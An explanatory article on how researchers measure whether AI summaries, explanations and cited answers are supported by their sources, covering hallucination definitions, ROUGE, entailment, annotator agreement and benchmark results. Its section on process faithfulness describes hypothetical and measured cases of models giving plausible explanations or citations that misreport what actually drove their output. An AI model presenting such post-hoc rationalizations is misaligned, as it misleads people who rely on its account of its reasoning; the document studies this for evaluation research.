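# Measuring whether summaries and explanations are supported by their sources

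## What it means for a text to be supported by its source

When a language model writes a summary, an explanation or an answer, it usually works from a source, such as an article, a case file or a few retrieved documents. The text is supported by that source if a reader could find everything in the text there or infer it from what the source says. Models sometimes add or distort content, and researchers measure how often this happens using human readers, purpose-built scoring models and general language models.

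A news story about London's 2016 mayoral election shows what goes wrong. In the BBC's *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate*, the MP Zac Goldsmith has just won his party's online primary, Boris Johnson is the current mayor, and Labour's Sadiq Khan is likely to be the main rival. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, printed the one-sentence summaries that five systems of the time produced from this article. One summary had "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" winning the mayoralty. Another had "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as a candidate to be the next mayor, and a third had an MP named Zac Goldwin trying to become Labour's candidate. All of them are fluent and on topic, so a reader without the article would have little reason to doubt them. (People slip too: the paper's own description of the article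 calls the winner "Zac Smith".)

Maynez and colleagues use the word hallucination for any part of a summary that the document does not support, except paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. They distinguish two types by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misstates material from the document, such as a claim that Khan had been mayor when the article mentions him and the office but not that he had held it. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document, such as the first name "Nigel".

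Later papers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. Maynez and colleagues (2020) class the phrase "former London mayoral candidate", which one of the five summaries used for Goldsmith, as intrinsic, although the article does not deny that he had stood before. *Trust but Verify*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), reserves "intrinsic" for content that contradicts the source, which would make the phrase extrinsic. *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data, and gives the example of a model describing a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. Under this scheme, anything the input fails to support is intrinsic, including "Nigel". A percentage of "extrinsic hallucinations" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used. When a text has a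 given source, the 2020 definition is more practical because it can be applied without inspecting a training set.

### What counts as the source

In summarisation the source is the document, or the part of it that the system received.

When a model explains a verdict or a recommendation, the source is the evidence it was given. *FaithLens* (2025) is a typical example. It detects unsupported claims by having a model read a document and a claim, decide whether the document supports everything in the claim, and give its reasons. Those reasons need a separate check because they may misquote the document even when the verdict is right. For a recommendation to refuse a loan, the source would be the applicant's record, which may well be a table.

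When a system answers questions from documents, its source is the documents that the user supplied or a search step retrieved. (Answering with a search step is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.) Many such systems attach citations, which narrow the source for each cited statement. The cited document must support the statement, even if another retrieved document does.

### Truth, relevance and completeness

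Support is a relation between two texts, and whether a claim is true doesn't determine whether its source supports it. Suppose a document says Google was founded in 2001, and a model asked to work from that document answers 1998. The answer is correct but unsupported. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses this example as an objection to separating faithfulness from factuality, but it seems to be a better argument for separating them.

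A claim can become true or false over time, but whether a given source supports it does not change. Khan beat Goldsmith in May 2016, as the American broadcaster GBH's *London elects first Muslim mayor Sadiq Khan of the Labour Party* (2016) reported. From then on, "former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith" was accurate, but the source article still does not support it. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is not yet true. London City Hall's *City Hall commemorates generations of service and sacrifice at annual Remembrance Service* (2026) reports that he attended a remembrance service as mayor in November 2026.

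Researchers disagree about whether adding a true statement that isn't in the source counts as a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept background knowledge if it makes the summary better and the summary is still factual. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic metrics across eleven datasets, judges a text only against its source, because what people accept as true of the world depends on their own knowledge and beliefs. This stricter rule suits measurement because two annotators with the same document have the same evidence. Researchers have also turned it into a formal test, which a sentence passes if one could truthfully put "according to the source" in front of it.

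A summary can be fully supported by its source and still leave out what matters. The BBC article fully supports "Zac Goldsmith went to Eton", but that sentence would be a useless summary of it. Maynez and colleagues note that one can game any measure that checks only support by using the document's first sentence as the summary, since a document always supports its own first sentence.

Completeness concerns what a text leaves out. A summary reporting that Goldsmith took 70% of the vote in an online primary would contain nothing unsupported, but it would omit that only 9,227 people voted and that some Conservatives wanted an inquiry. Lamsiyah and colleagues count omission as a breach of faithfulness, whereas under the definition in *TRUE* an extract can be perfectly consistent with its source. The narrower definition is easier to apply because an annotator can check what a summary contains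 line by line. To judge an omission, the annotator must first decide what mattered in the source.

Citations raise the same two issues. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) discuss an answer to a question about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, spends in a coma. The answer has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", which add almost nothing to the question, and none for "three months", the fact the user wanted.

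### Two meanings of "faithful"

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from two meanings of the word "faithful," both given in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). In traditional work on text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it. In work on reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction. It helps to give these properties separate names. A text has source faithfulness if its source supports all of its content, and an explanation has process faithfulness if it correctly reports what led the model to its output.

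Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard account of process faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible explanation that misreports the reasoning may be the worst outcome in this case. For example, the explanation might cite two earlier convictions and a missed hearing, all in the defendant's file, when the model actually based its prediction on the defendant's postcode. The file would support every statement about the defendant's record, but the explanation would still be false as an account of the prediction.

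The same gap exists in question answering. Wallat and colleagues take the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and two retrieved documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. A model answers "Berlin" and cites both. The nightlife document doesn't support the answer. The other document does, but citing it may still mislead. If the model had already learned the answer in training and merely found a document that matched, the document played no part in producing the answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations failed the causal condition. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control that the earlier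 method lacked and put the figure at roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia.

Source faithfulness and process faithfulness need different methods. A person or a model can check source faithfulness by comparing the text with its source. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement for process faithfulness, because a reader who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers intervene instead, for instance by deleting the input words that the explanation names as decisive and checking whether the prediction changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls such tests proxies, each with its own assumptions, and warns that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

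### Why word overlap misses unsupported content

For years the usual automatic score for a summary was ROUGE, which measures how many words the summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. It does not use the source document. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. In the version that Maynez and colleagues report, ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts, times 100.

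Their data come from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. The opening sentence of each article is the reference, and the systems receive the rest. For the Goldsmith story, the reference begins "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election" and has sixteen words. The best machine summary has eleven words and shares nine with the reference, so its score is 2 × 9 / (16 + 11), or 66.7%.

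| Machine summary (opening words) | Unsupported content | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" | None | 66.7 |
| "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith" | The earlier candidacy | 50.0 |
| "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" | First name, party post, election win | 45.7 |
| "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid" | Surname, the Labour candidacy, "2016" | 42.4 |
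| "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" | Khan's past term as mayor | 35.3 |

The supported summary comes top, which looks reassuring until one changes a word. Put "Nigel" for "Zac" in it and the score falls only to 59.3, still well clear of the other four. A sentence such as "The MP for Richmond Park won the Tory nomination for mayor of London" has full support in the article and would score 34.5, just below the summary that makes Khan a former mayor. (This counts "mayor" and "mayoral" as the same word, as the published scores do.)

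The year "2016" in the reference is an extrinsic hallucination, although it is true. It appears only in the article's opening sentence, which the systems never received. The rest of the article has Johnson stepping down "next year", which readers can't identify as 2016 without a publication date. A system would still gain by guessing the year, since adding "2016" to the best summary would raise its score from 66.7 to 71.4.

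These problems don't make ROUGE a bad measure of whether a summary covers the content a person would have chosen, which was its original purpose. Lamsiyah and colleagues recall that older summarisers mostly copied sentences from the document. A copied sentence rarely contains a claim that the document does not, so the weakness became serious only once systems began to write their own sentences.

### Entailment and the statistics of agreement

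A better test of a summary is whether its source entails it. In language processing, one text entails another if a person who reads the first would typically conclude that the second is most probably true. Entailment in logic is stricter, because the conclusion must hold in every possible circumstance. The BBC article entails that Boris Johnson has served as mayor, because it describes him as stepping down after two terms. It contradicts the statement that Khan is the current mayor, and it is neutral towards the statement that Goldsmith had stood before. Contradicted and neutral statements both count as unsupported. Entailment also has a direction, since an article entails a good summary of it but the summary does not entail the article. Natural language inference (NLI) models classify pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and many automatic measures of support build on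 them.

Any such measure must be tested against human labels, which are only useful if people agree on them. Raw agreement can be misleading because it includes agreement by chance. Two annotators who each mark 90% of summaries as supported, at random, will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two annotators with the same 90% rate agree on 90% of items, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction by comparing observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle any number of annotators, missing labels and graded scales. On both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

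Correlation measures how closely a metric's ranking of items matches human judges' ranking, from 1 for identical rankings through 0 for no relation to −1 for reversed ones. For the summaries that Maynez and colleagues collected, an entailment model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1. Some studies correlate average scores for whole systems instead of scores for single summaries. According to *TRUE*, system-level correlations may help to rank systems but show little about whether the metric can detect a particular bad summary.

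Accuracy on single items is easier to interpret, but it depends on the proportion of supported and unsupported items. In the datasets that *TRUE* brings together, the share of texts consistent with their sources ranges from 10.2% to 81.6%. A metric that rejected every text would be about 90% accurate on the dataset with the lowest share, and one that accepted every text would be about 82% accurate on the dataset with the highest. Balanced accuracy averages a metric's accuracy on supported items and its accuracy on unsupported items, so both of these useless metrics would score 50%.

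Many metrics produce a score, and the user must choose the cut-off below which a text counts as unsupported. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a metric without a chosen cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly picked supported item scores higher than a randomly picked unsupported one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A metric with a high AUROC can still fail in use if the cut-off that suits one collection of documents is wrong for the next.

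## Definitions of support and the cases that divide them

Agreement statistics and AUROC both start from human labels, and annotators can label consistently only if they mean the same thing by "supported". *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the "according to the source" test, which many later studies adopted. A text that passes the test is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Most of the definition concerns how to settle what the text means before applying the test.

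### The "according to" test

The simplest case is a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only when it was written. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies because the date of writing fixes what "15 years ago" means. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify because the reader can't tell who "he" is. Rashkin and colleagues also exclude "George Harrison was 25 years old" because it doesn't specify when he was that age.

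Suppose a system supplies a standalone proposition s with a passage P. The proposition is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence, which the definition does not fix. The hearer need not believe P.

Most sentences that systems write depend on what came before them. Imagine that a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, the system names *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968, and the user asks how old he was at the time. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". The linguistic context of this reply is everything the two have said so far, in order and with the speakers marked. Its explicature is a paraphrase that has the same truth conditions and makes sense without the context, here "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The bare answer "25 years old" would have the same explicature.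 A sentence in context is AIS if it meets four conditions:

1. The system supplies a source passage with the sentence.
2. The sentence has a clear meaning in its context.
3. Its explicature is a standalone proposition.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to P" followed by the explicature.

The reply "it was 25" fails the second condition because it is unclear what "it" refers to. The question "Have you heard that album?" is clear enough, but it fails the third condition because it asserts nothing.

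The explicature has to come from the conversation, never from the source. Otherwise a charitable reader could use the source to clarify a vague sentence and then find that the source supports the clarified version. A summary usually has no conversation before it, so it has to be understandable on its own.

### What the hearer may bring

In the Harrison example, the source passage gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, but it does not give his age. The hearer has to take "his debut solo album" as Harrison's, subtract 1943 from 1968 to get 25, and check that his birthday had passed by November. Rashkin and colleagues accept the claim because the passage supplies the dates and the rest is ordinary reading and arithmetic.

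Rashkin and colleagues' example about films is harder to judge. The passage gives running times of 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. The claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the passage never mentions *The Lord of the Rings*, so the hearer must already know that these three films make up the trilogy and must assume that all three figures are for theatrical editions, which the passage states only for the first. Rashkin and colleagues don't say whether the passage supports the claim, but they note that such background knowledge varies from person to person.

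Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that the "generic hearer" hides differences in what readers know. One of their documents says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who follow golf will see this as a paraphrase because the Masters winner receives a green jacket, but others will find no mention of the tournament in the document. The objection is a little unfair because Rashkin and colleagues concede that culture and expertise will affect real annotators, although they offer no rule for handling those effects.

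Ding and colleagues define four categories using the document, D, and outside knowledge of the world, E, which are assumed not to conflict. A sentence is supported if D entails it and contradicting if D entails its negation. It is "Out-Dependent" if D alone does not entail it but D and E together do, and fabricated if even D and E together do not. The Masters sentence is Out-Dependent, and the trilogy claim would be too. Knowledge of the language counts as part of D, but it can be hard to separate from knowledge of the world. For example, a reader who takes a "converted trawler" to be a fishing boat could be relying on knowledge of the word or of ships.

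That trawler comes from *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), which collects sentences that are faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. In one, Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article supports the sentence if Brexit is read as a separate event, but not if it is read as a subject of Trump's comments. Linguists found ambiguities of some kind in 131 of 770 sentences summarising meetings, or 17%, whereas Ding and colleagues put fewer than 1% of theirs in the ambiguous class. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, because Koupaee and colleagues also count unstated inferences, such as a summary in which parents "jumped in" to a pit when the source says only that they rescued their son from it.

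Written instructions differ on such cases. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) lets a summary replace a broad term with a more specific one, or the reverse, and draw reasonable implications that the original meaning supports. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) allows only what the source states directly or trivially entails, and it requires the label "not faithful" in doubtful cases. An annotator could accept the fishing boat under the first instructions and reject it under the second.

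### True additions

A deeper disagreement is about correct statements that the source does not contain. *TRUE* rejects them, while Maynez and colleagues accept them if they improve the summary.

One argument for accepting correct information that is not in the source is that human writers add it too. Maynez and colleagues point out that a summary is by definition in its writer's own words, and writers draw on what they know. A good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience has to reflect an understanding of that audience. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of an article about asylum quotas that refers only to "Mr Juncker". The machine summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps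 a reader who has not heard of him.

Human summaries contain the same kind of addition. One in the AIS study says that the football club Blackpool are bottom of their division, which the article never mentions, perhaps because the journalist expected sports readers to know the table. In XSum, all three annotators marked at least one unsupported word in 76.9% of the BBC's opening sentences. This high rate makes the standard look too strict, but it is partly an artefact of the dataset, which treats the opening sentences as summaries of the text below them, although journalists wrote them to introduce the articles.

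The best early argument against additions was that machines usually got them wrong. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the hallucinations from their best system were erroneous. Cao and colleagues then checked names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by BART, a newer model, and found that 441 of the 862 it had added were correct. These figures are not directly comparable, because Maynez and colleagues judged whole sentences, so one false detail made the sentence false, while Cao and colleagues judged each item separately. Still, additions do seem to have become more accurate. When GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, departed from the source, what it wrote was more often true than false. Ding and colleagues classed about 6% of its sentences as unfaithful and 16% as Out-Dependent or ambiguous, mostly Out-Dependent.

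So the strict rule now needs other arguments. *TRUE* appeals to consistency with related tasks such as textual entailment and question answering, which are also judged against a given text alone. Another argument is the work required to check information that isn't in the source. Cao and colleagues had to search the web for each added item and counted it as false if they found nothing either way. Annotators for Ding and colleagues had to cite a reliable page for every Out-Dependent sentence.

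The reader's purpose also matters. A true answer can mislead someone who asks what a document says, as in the example of Google's founding date. That example shows that truth alone is too loose a test, though it does not refute Maynez and colleagues, who told annotators to treat anything that contradicts the document as not factual. Additions that contradict nothing, such as Juncker's title, do little harm unless the user needs to know exactly what the document contained, as a lawyer reading a witness statement would.

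The choice of rule can change which model looks best. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates "unwanted" hallucinations from "benign" ones, which go beyond the source but would be accepted or welcomed by a reader, and "questionable" ones, on which people may disagree. The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one fault for four of the ten models tested, all from 2024 or earlier.

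| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 52 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44 | 54 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 62 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52 | 59 | 66 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is slightly ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash if only unwanted content counts, and 18 points behind if everything does. Its rank among the ten models falls from fourth to joint seventh. (The percentages are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so they are no guide to ordinary use.)

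It is sensible to label true additions separately, so that anyone using the labels can calculate either a strict score or a lenient one. A single yes-or-no label commits every later user to the annotators' policy. For GPT-5, the strict score would be about 22% of sentences and the lenient one about 6%. Rashkin and colleagues similarly say that their framework lets users decide how strict to be.

### One unsupported sentence in eight

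Scoring a whole summary requires a rule for combining judgments about its sentences. Rashkin and colleagues treat the whole output as unattributable if any part of it is unsupported. *TRUE* does the same when it converts sentence labels into summary labels. The alternative is to report the share of sentences that the source supports.

The share of sentences that are supported can be much higher than the share of summaries that are fully supported. Suppose each sentence has a 0.95 chance of being supported, independently of the others. The chance that a summary of n sentences is fully supported is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 90% for two sentences, 66% for eight and 44% for sixteen. A developer could truthfully advertise that 95% of a system's sentences are supported even though about a third of its eight-sentence summaries contain an unsupported sentence. For 95% of those summaries to be fully supported,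 each sentence would need a 99.4% chance of being supported.

If 95% of sentences are supported, the share of eight-sentence summaries with no unsupported sentences can be anywhere from 60% to 95%. These summaries contain 0.4 unsupported sentences on average. The share is 60% if no summary has more than one unsupported sentence, and 95% if all the errors fall in summaries that are wrong throughout. Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misreads a document may get several sentences wrong. Determining the actual share requires labels for whole summaries.

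The strict rule suits a user who will act on the summary without checking it, but it penalizes long summaries, so a system can improve its score by writing less. Averaging rewards padding instead. A summary with one false sentence in eight scores 87.5%, and adding eight supported sentences would raise this to 93.75% without removing the error. Neither rule distinguishes a wrong middle initial from a wrong diagnosis. *Averaging Bias* argues that human annotators may also average without being asked to.

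Averaging can also miss errors that no single sentence contains. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries because sentences that are each supported can say something false in combination. For example, a summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith's selection could copy two sentences word for word, first the one saying that the current mayor, Boris Johnson, will step down next year, and then one that begins "He beat London Assembly Member Andrew Boff". In the article "he" refers to Goldsmith, but in the summary it refers to Johnson, who did not run in that contest, so the second sentence has a different explicature.

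### Copying, omission and emphasis

Copied sentences usually score well for support, and not only when they come first in a document. In the AIS study, a system that only copied sentences scored 99.4%. This makes it hard to tell whether a system with a better score has become more accurate or just copies more.

*Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect for the models of the time. The researchers used two datasets: Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from a news article's first sentence, and WikiHow, where the task is to summarise a paragraph of instructions in one sentence. They sorted the training examples into quarters by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the source, and trained a copy of BART on each quarter. Three crowdworkers then judged each model's summaries of 200 articles.

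| Training quarter | Gigaword coverage | Gigaword faithful | WikiHow coverage | WikiHow faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least copied | 50% | 72% | 81% | 68% |
| Second | 61% | 80% | 85% | 76% |
| Third | 74% | 87% | 88% | 80% |
| Most copied | 87% | 89% | 90% | 91% |

Faithfulness rose by 17 points on Gigaword and 23 on WikiHow as the models copied more, although nothing in the training aimed at faithfulness. Ladhak and colleagues therefore proposed measuring effective faithfulness, the gain over a control model that copies equally often. On Gigaword, a method that discards training examples the model finds hard to predict raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised coverage, the measure of copying, from 76.1% to 79.6%. Linear interpolation between the two nearest controls gives about 87.8% faithfulness at that coverage, so the method did not improve effective faithfulness.

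The trade-off was avoidable even then. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgements to pick the most faithful and least copied of the four outputs for each article, faithfulness reached 98% at a coverage of only 64%. The models could often rephrase faithfully, but it took human judgements to identify the outputs where they had. These results are for 2021 systems and are weak evidence of how much faithfulness current models lose by rephrasing.

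Omission is a harder problem for any support score. One document in Koupaee and colleagues' collection reports good evidence that medical cannabis relieves chronic pain and the nausea of chemotherapy, and little or none that it helps with depression, headaches or epilepsy. A summary of the document ends with the claim that "there is limited or no convincing evidence that it works". Those words appear in the document, but they refer only to depression, headaches and epilepsy. Koupaee and colleagues class the summary as ambiguous.

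A summary can also mislead by omission when its source supports every claim. One summary might say only that experts see a clear therapeutic role for cannabis, and another only that the evidence for epilepsy is weak. The source fully supports both, but their readers would come away with opposite impressions.

Definitions differ on whether omission counts against support. Under the guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation*, a sentence stays consistent even if it omits some or all specific details. Annotators following the AIS instructions must fail a text that misrepresents its source through misleading wording or missing context, and must consider whether the source's author would agree with the interpretation. The AIS approach is closer to what readers care about, but it again requires a judgement about what mattered in the source.

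Others measure omission separately. An omitted fact leaves no words in the summary to check, so *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) instead replaces a fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much the model's probability for the same summary changes. The change should be larger for a summary that states the fact than for one that omits it. The new wording may also affect the probability, so the method has to separate that effect from the effect of changing the fact.

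*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns that a system that rewrites a news summary too aggressively may correct its facts but unintentionally change the original report's emphasis.

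## How people have been asked to judge support

After defining support, researchers still have to decide whether annotators judge words, sentences or whole texts, what they see while judging, and how to combine their answers when they disagree. Changing only the way answers are combined can more than halve the share of summaries that count as faithful.

### Marking the unsupported words

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 BBC articles at random from XSum and collected five one-sentence summaries of each. Four came from different systems, and the fifth was the article's opening sentence, written by a journalist. Annotators marked every stretch of words that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. They had trained in two pilot rounds and were instructed to ignore every other aspect of quality. Three annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries.

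The table shows the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer built on BERT, a pretrained model | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
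| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

Going by the last column, the journalists did no better than the machines. But they misstated the article much less often, and some of their intrinsic hallucinations were probably harmless. For example, Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without saying that he holds it. A journalist who writes "President Obama" combines the two in a way that the article does not support.

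In a second study, Maynez and colleagues examined which of the machines' hallucinations were true. Three annotators judged each summary true or false, using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. The journalists' sentences were left out because they were presumed to be true. For the BERT-based system, all three annotators accepted 7.8% of the 500 summaries as true despite their unsupported words. That is 10.7% of its unfaithful summaries, slightly more than the paper's figure of under 10%. In total, 34.7% of the system's summaries were either faithful or true, compared with 25% to 27% for the other three systems.

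Marking words also shows how much of a summary is unsupported, which can change how systems rank. The copying network had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic hallucinations than the BERT-based system, but annotators marked more extrinsic words in its summaries (12,075 against 9,302).

The annotators agreed fairly well on which words to mark. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators, was between 0.67 and 0.73. Agreement has sometimes been lower in later studies. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups marked errors in the same summaries. On the longer texts, one group made 176 marks and the other made 154. The overlap between the groups, on a scale where 1 means identical marks, was never above 0.34. The tasks and error categories differed between the two studies, but the amount of unsupported text may matter too. Errors are hard to miss when they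 are as large as those in the 2020 study, where each annotator marked an average of six to eight extrinsic words per single-sentence summary.

### Three votes or two

Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked the same word. By that rule, 23.4% of the summaries were faithful on average. *TRUE* uses the same annotations but counts a summary as hallucinated if a majority of annotators marked anything in it, even if they marked different words. By that rule, only 10.2% are faithful. The change of rule alone moves about 330 summaries from faithful to unfaithful.

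If two annotators mark "former" in "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith" and the third does not, the summary is faithful under the first rule and unfaithful under the second. The rules would also give different results if all three annotators marked different words.

The study of true hallucinations seems to have used a third rule, under which one annotator's mark was enough to include a summary. It covered 1,869 of the 2,000 machine summaries, whereas requiring unanimous marks would have selected about 1,531. If so, only 6.6% of the machine summaries had no marks.

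Requiring more annotators to object reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Suppose three annotators each notice a given error 80% of the time and wrongly object to 10% of supported summaries, independently of one another. Requiring all three to object would catch 51% of errors and reject almost no supported summaries. Requiring two would catch 90% of errors and reject 3% of supported summaries, while requiring only one would catch 99% and reject 27%. A majority looks like the best compromise on these invented numbers, but real annotators tend to miss the same difficult errors. Publishing the separate votes lets later users apply their own rule, as *TRUE* could do here.

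### Hiding the source at first

The AIS definition requires a text to be understandable without its source, and Rashkin and colleagues built this requirement into the task. Annotators first saw only the system's text and any earlier conversation, and said whether they could interpret all of the text. If they could, they then saw the source and said whether it supported everything in the text. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at first was crucial to keeping annotators strict about unclear wording.

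Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad trained for the task. Five of them judged each text, and the majority decided. The texts, 200 per system, came from four datasets: two sets of conversational questions (QReCC and Wizard of Wikipedia), news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) and one-sentence descriptions of Wikipedia tables (ToTTo).

| Texts | Interpretable (%) | Supported, of those interpretable (%) |
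|---|---|---|
| QReCC, trained systems given the document | 98–99 | 87–88 |
| QReCC, trained systems not given the document | 58–60 | 22–25 |
| QReCC, human answers | 99 | 87.8 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, four systems | 84–100 | 20–92 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, human replies | 100 | 15.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail, three systems | 90 | 87–99 |
| CNN/DailyMail, human summaries | 86 | 54.1 |
| ToTTo, five systems | 79–91 | 85–89 |
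| ToTTo, human descriptions | 84 | 91.0 |

The systems that never received the document were a check on the method. Their low scores suggest that annotators were comparing answers with documents rather than accepting any plausible answer.

The last column leaves out every text that failed the first question, which can make a system look better than it is. A small model not trained on QReCC scored 82.6% for support, not far below the trained version's 87.9%. But annotators could interpret only 43% of its answers, so about 36% of its answers passed both questions, compared with 87% for the trained model.

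The low scores for human texts reflect what their writers were trying to do. Crowdworkers wrote the Wizard of Wikipedia replies to be engaging as well as informative, and one worker answered a question about Kentucky by saying that their parents were from there. The CNN/DailyMail summaries are highlights that journalists wrote to accompany their articles, so they can depend on a headline, a picture or what regular readers know. About 47% of them passed both questions. Even so, human summaries do not set an upper limit on faithfulness. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) reports faithfulness scores between 77 and 85 out of 100 for human summaries of screenplays, interviews, everyday conversations and meetings.

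Pairs of annotators gave the same answer to the support question 88% to 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.69 for news summaries to 0.79 for Wizard of Wikipedia. Annotators agreed less with experts. Two of the researchers judged 50 news summaries and 50 QReCC answers, discussed their differences, and compared their judgments with those of individual annotators. Alpha for support was 0.61 on the summaries and 0.54 on the answers. Alpha for whether a summary was interpretable was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

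The experts were usually stricter than the annotators. They rejected an answer about the singer John Mayer because the document called him only "mayer", while the annotators assumed this was the same man. They also failed some news highlights as too vague to interpret. The annotators' agreement therefore reflects shared habits as well as accuracy, and their leniency on the first question affects which texts reach the second.

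### Ratings and types of error

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had five crowdworkers and three experts rate 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Each person rated each summary on a scale from 1 to 5 for consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. The experts had all written about summarisation, two in academic papers and one in an undergraduate thesis.

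The crowdworkers' ratings, averaged by summary, had almost no correlation with the experts'. One summary of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover said that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and the crowdworkers gave it 3.4. Another summary was accurate but clumsily repetitive, and the experts gave it 5.0 while the crowdworkers gave it 3.2. The crowdworkers seem to have lowered their consistency ratings for bad writing.

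The experts did not agree well at first either, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49 for the crowdworkers. Their alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they reviewed large disagreements and could see one another's scores, so the higher figure does not measure independent agreement.

Ratings also make it hard to tell systems apart when most summaries are supported. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that 89% of the human consistency ratings in SummEval are 5s, and several systems average above 4.9. The scale does not specify how serious an error must be to lower a rating by one point or by three. *TRUE* accepts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5, which 81.6% of the summaries achieve. Requiring unanimity makes this rule strict, whereas it made the rule for the BBC summaries lenient, because those annotators had to agree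 that a summary was wrong.

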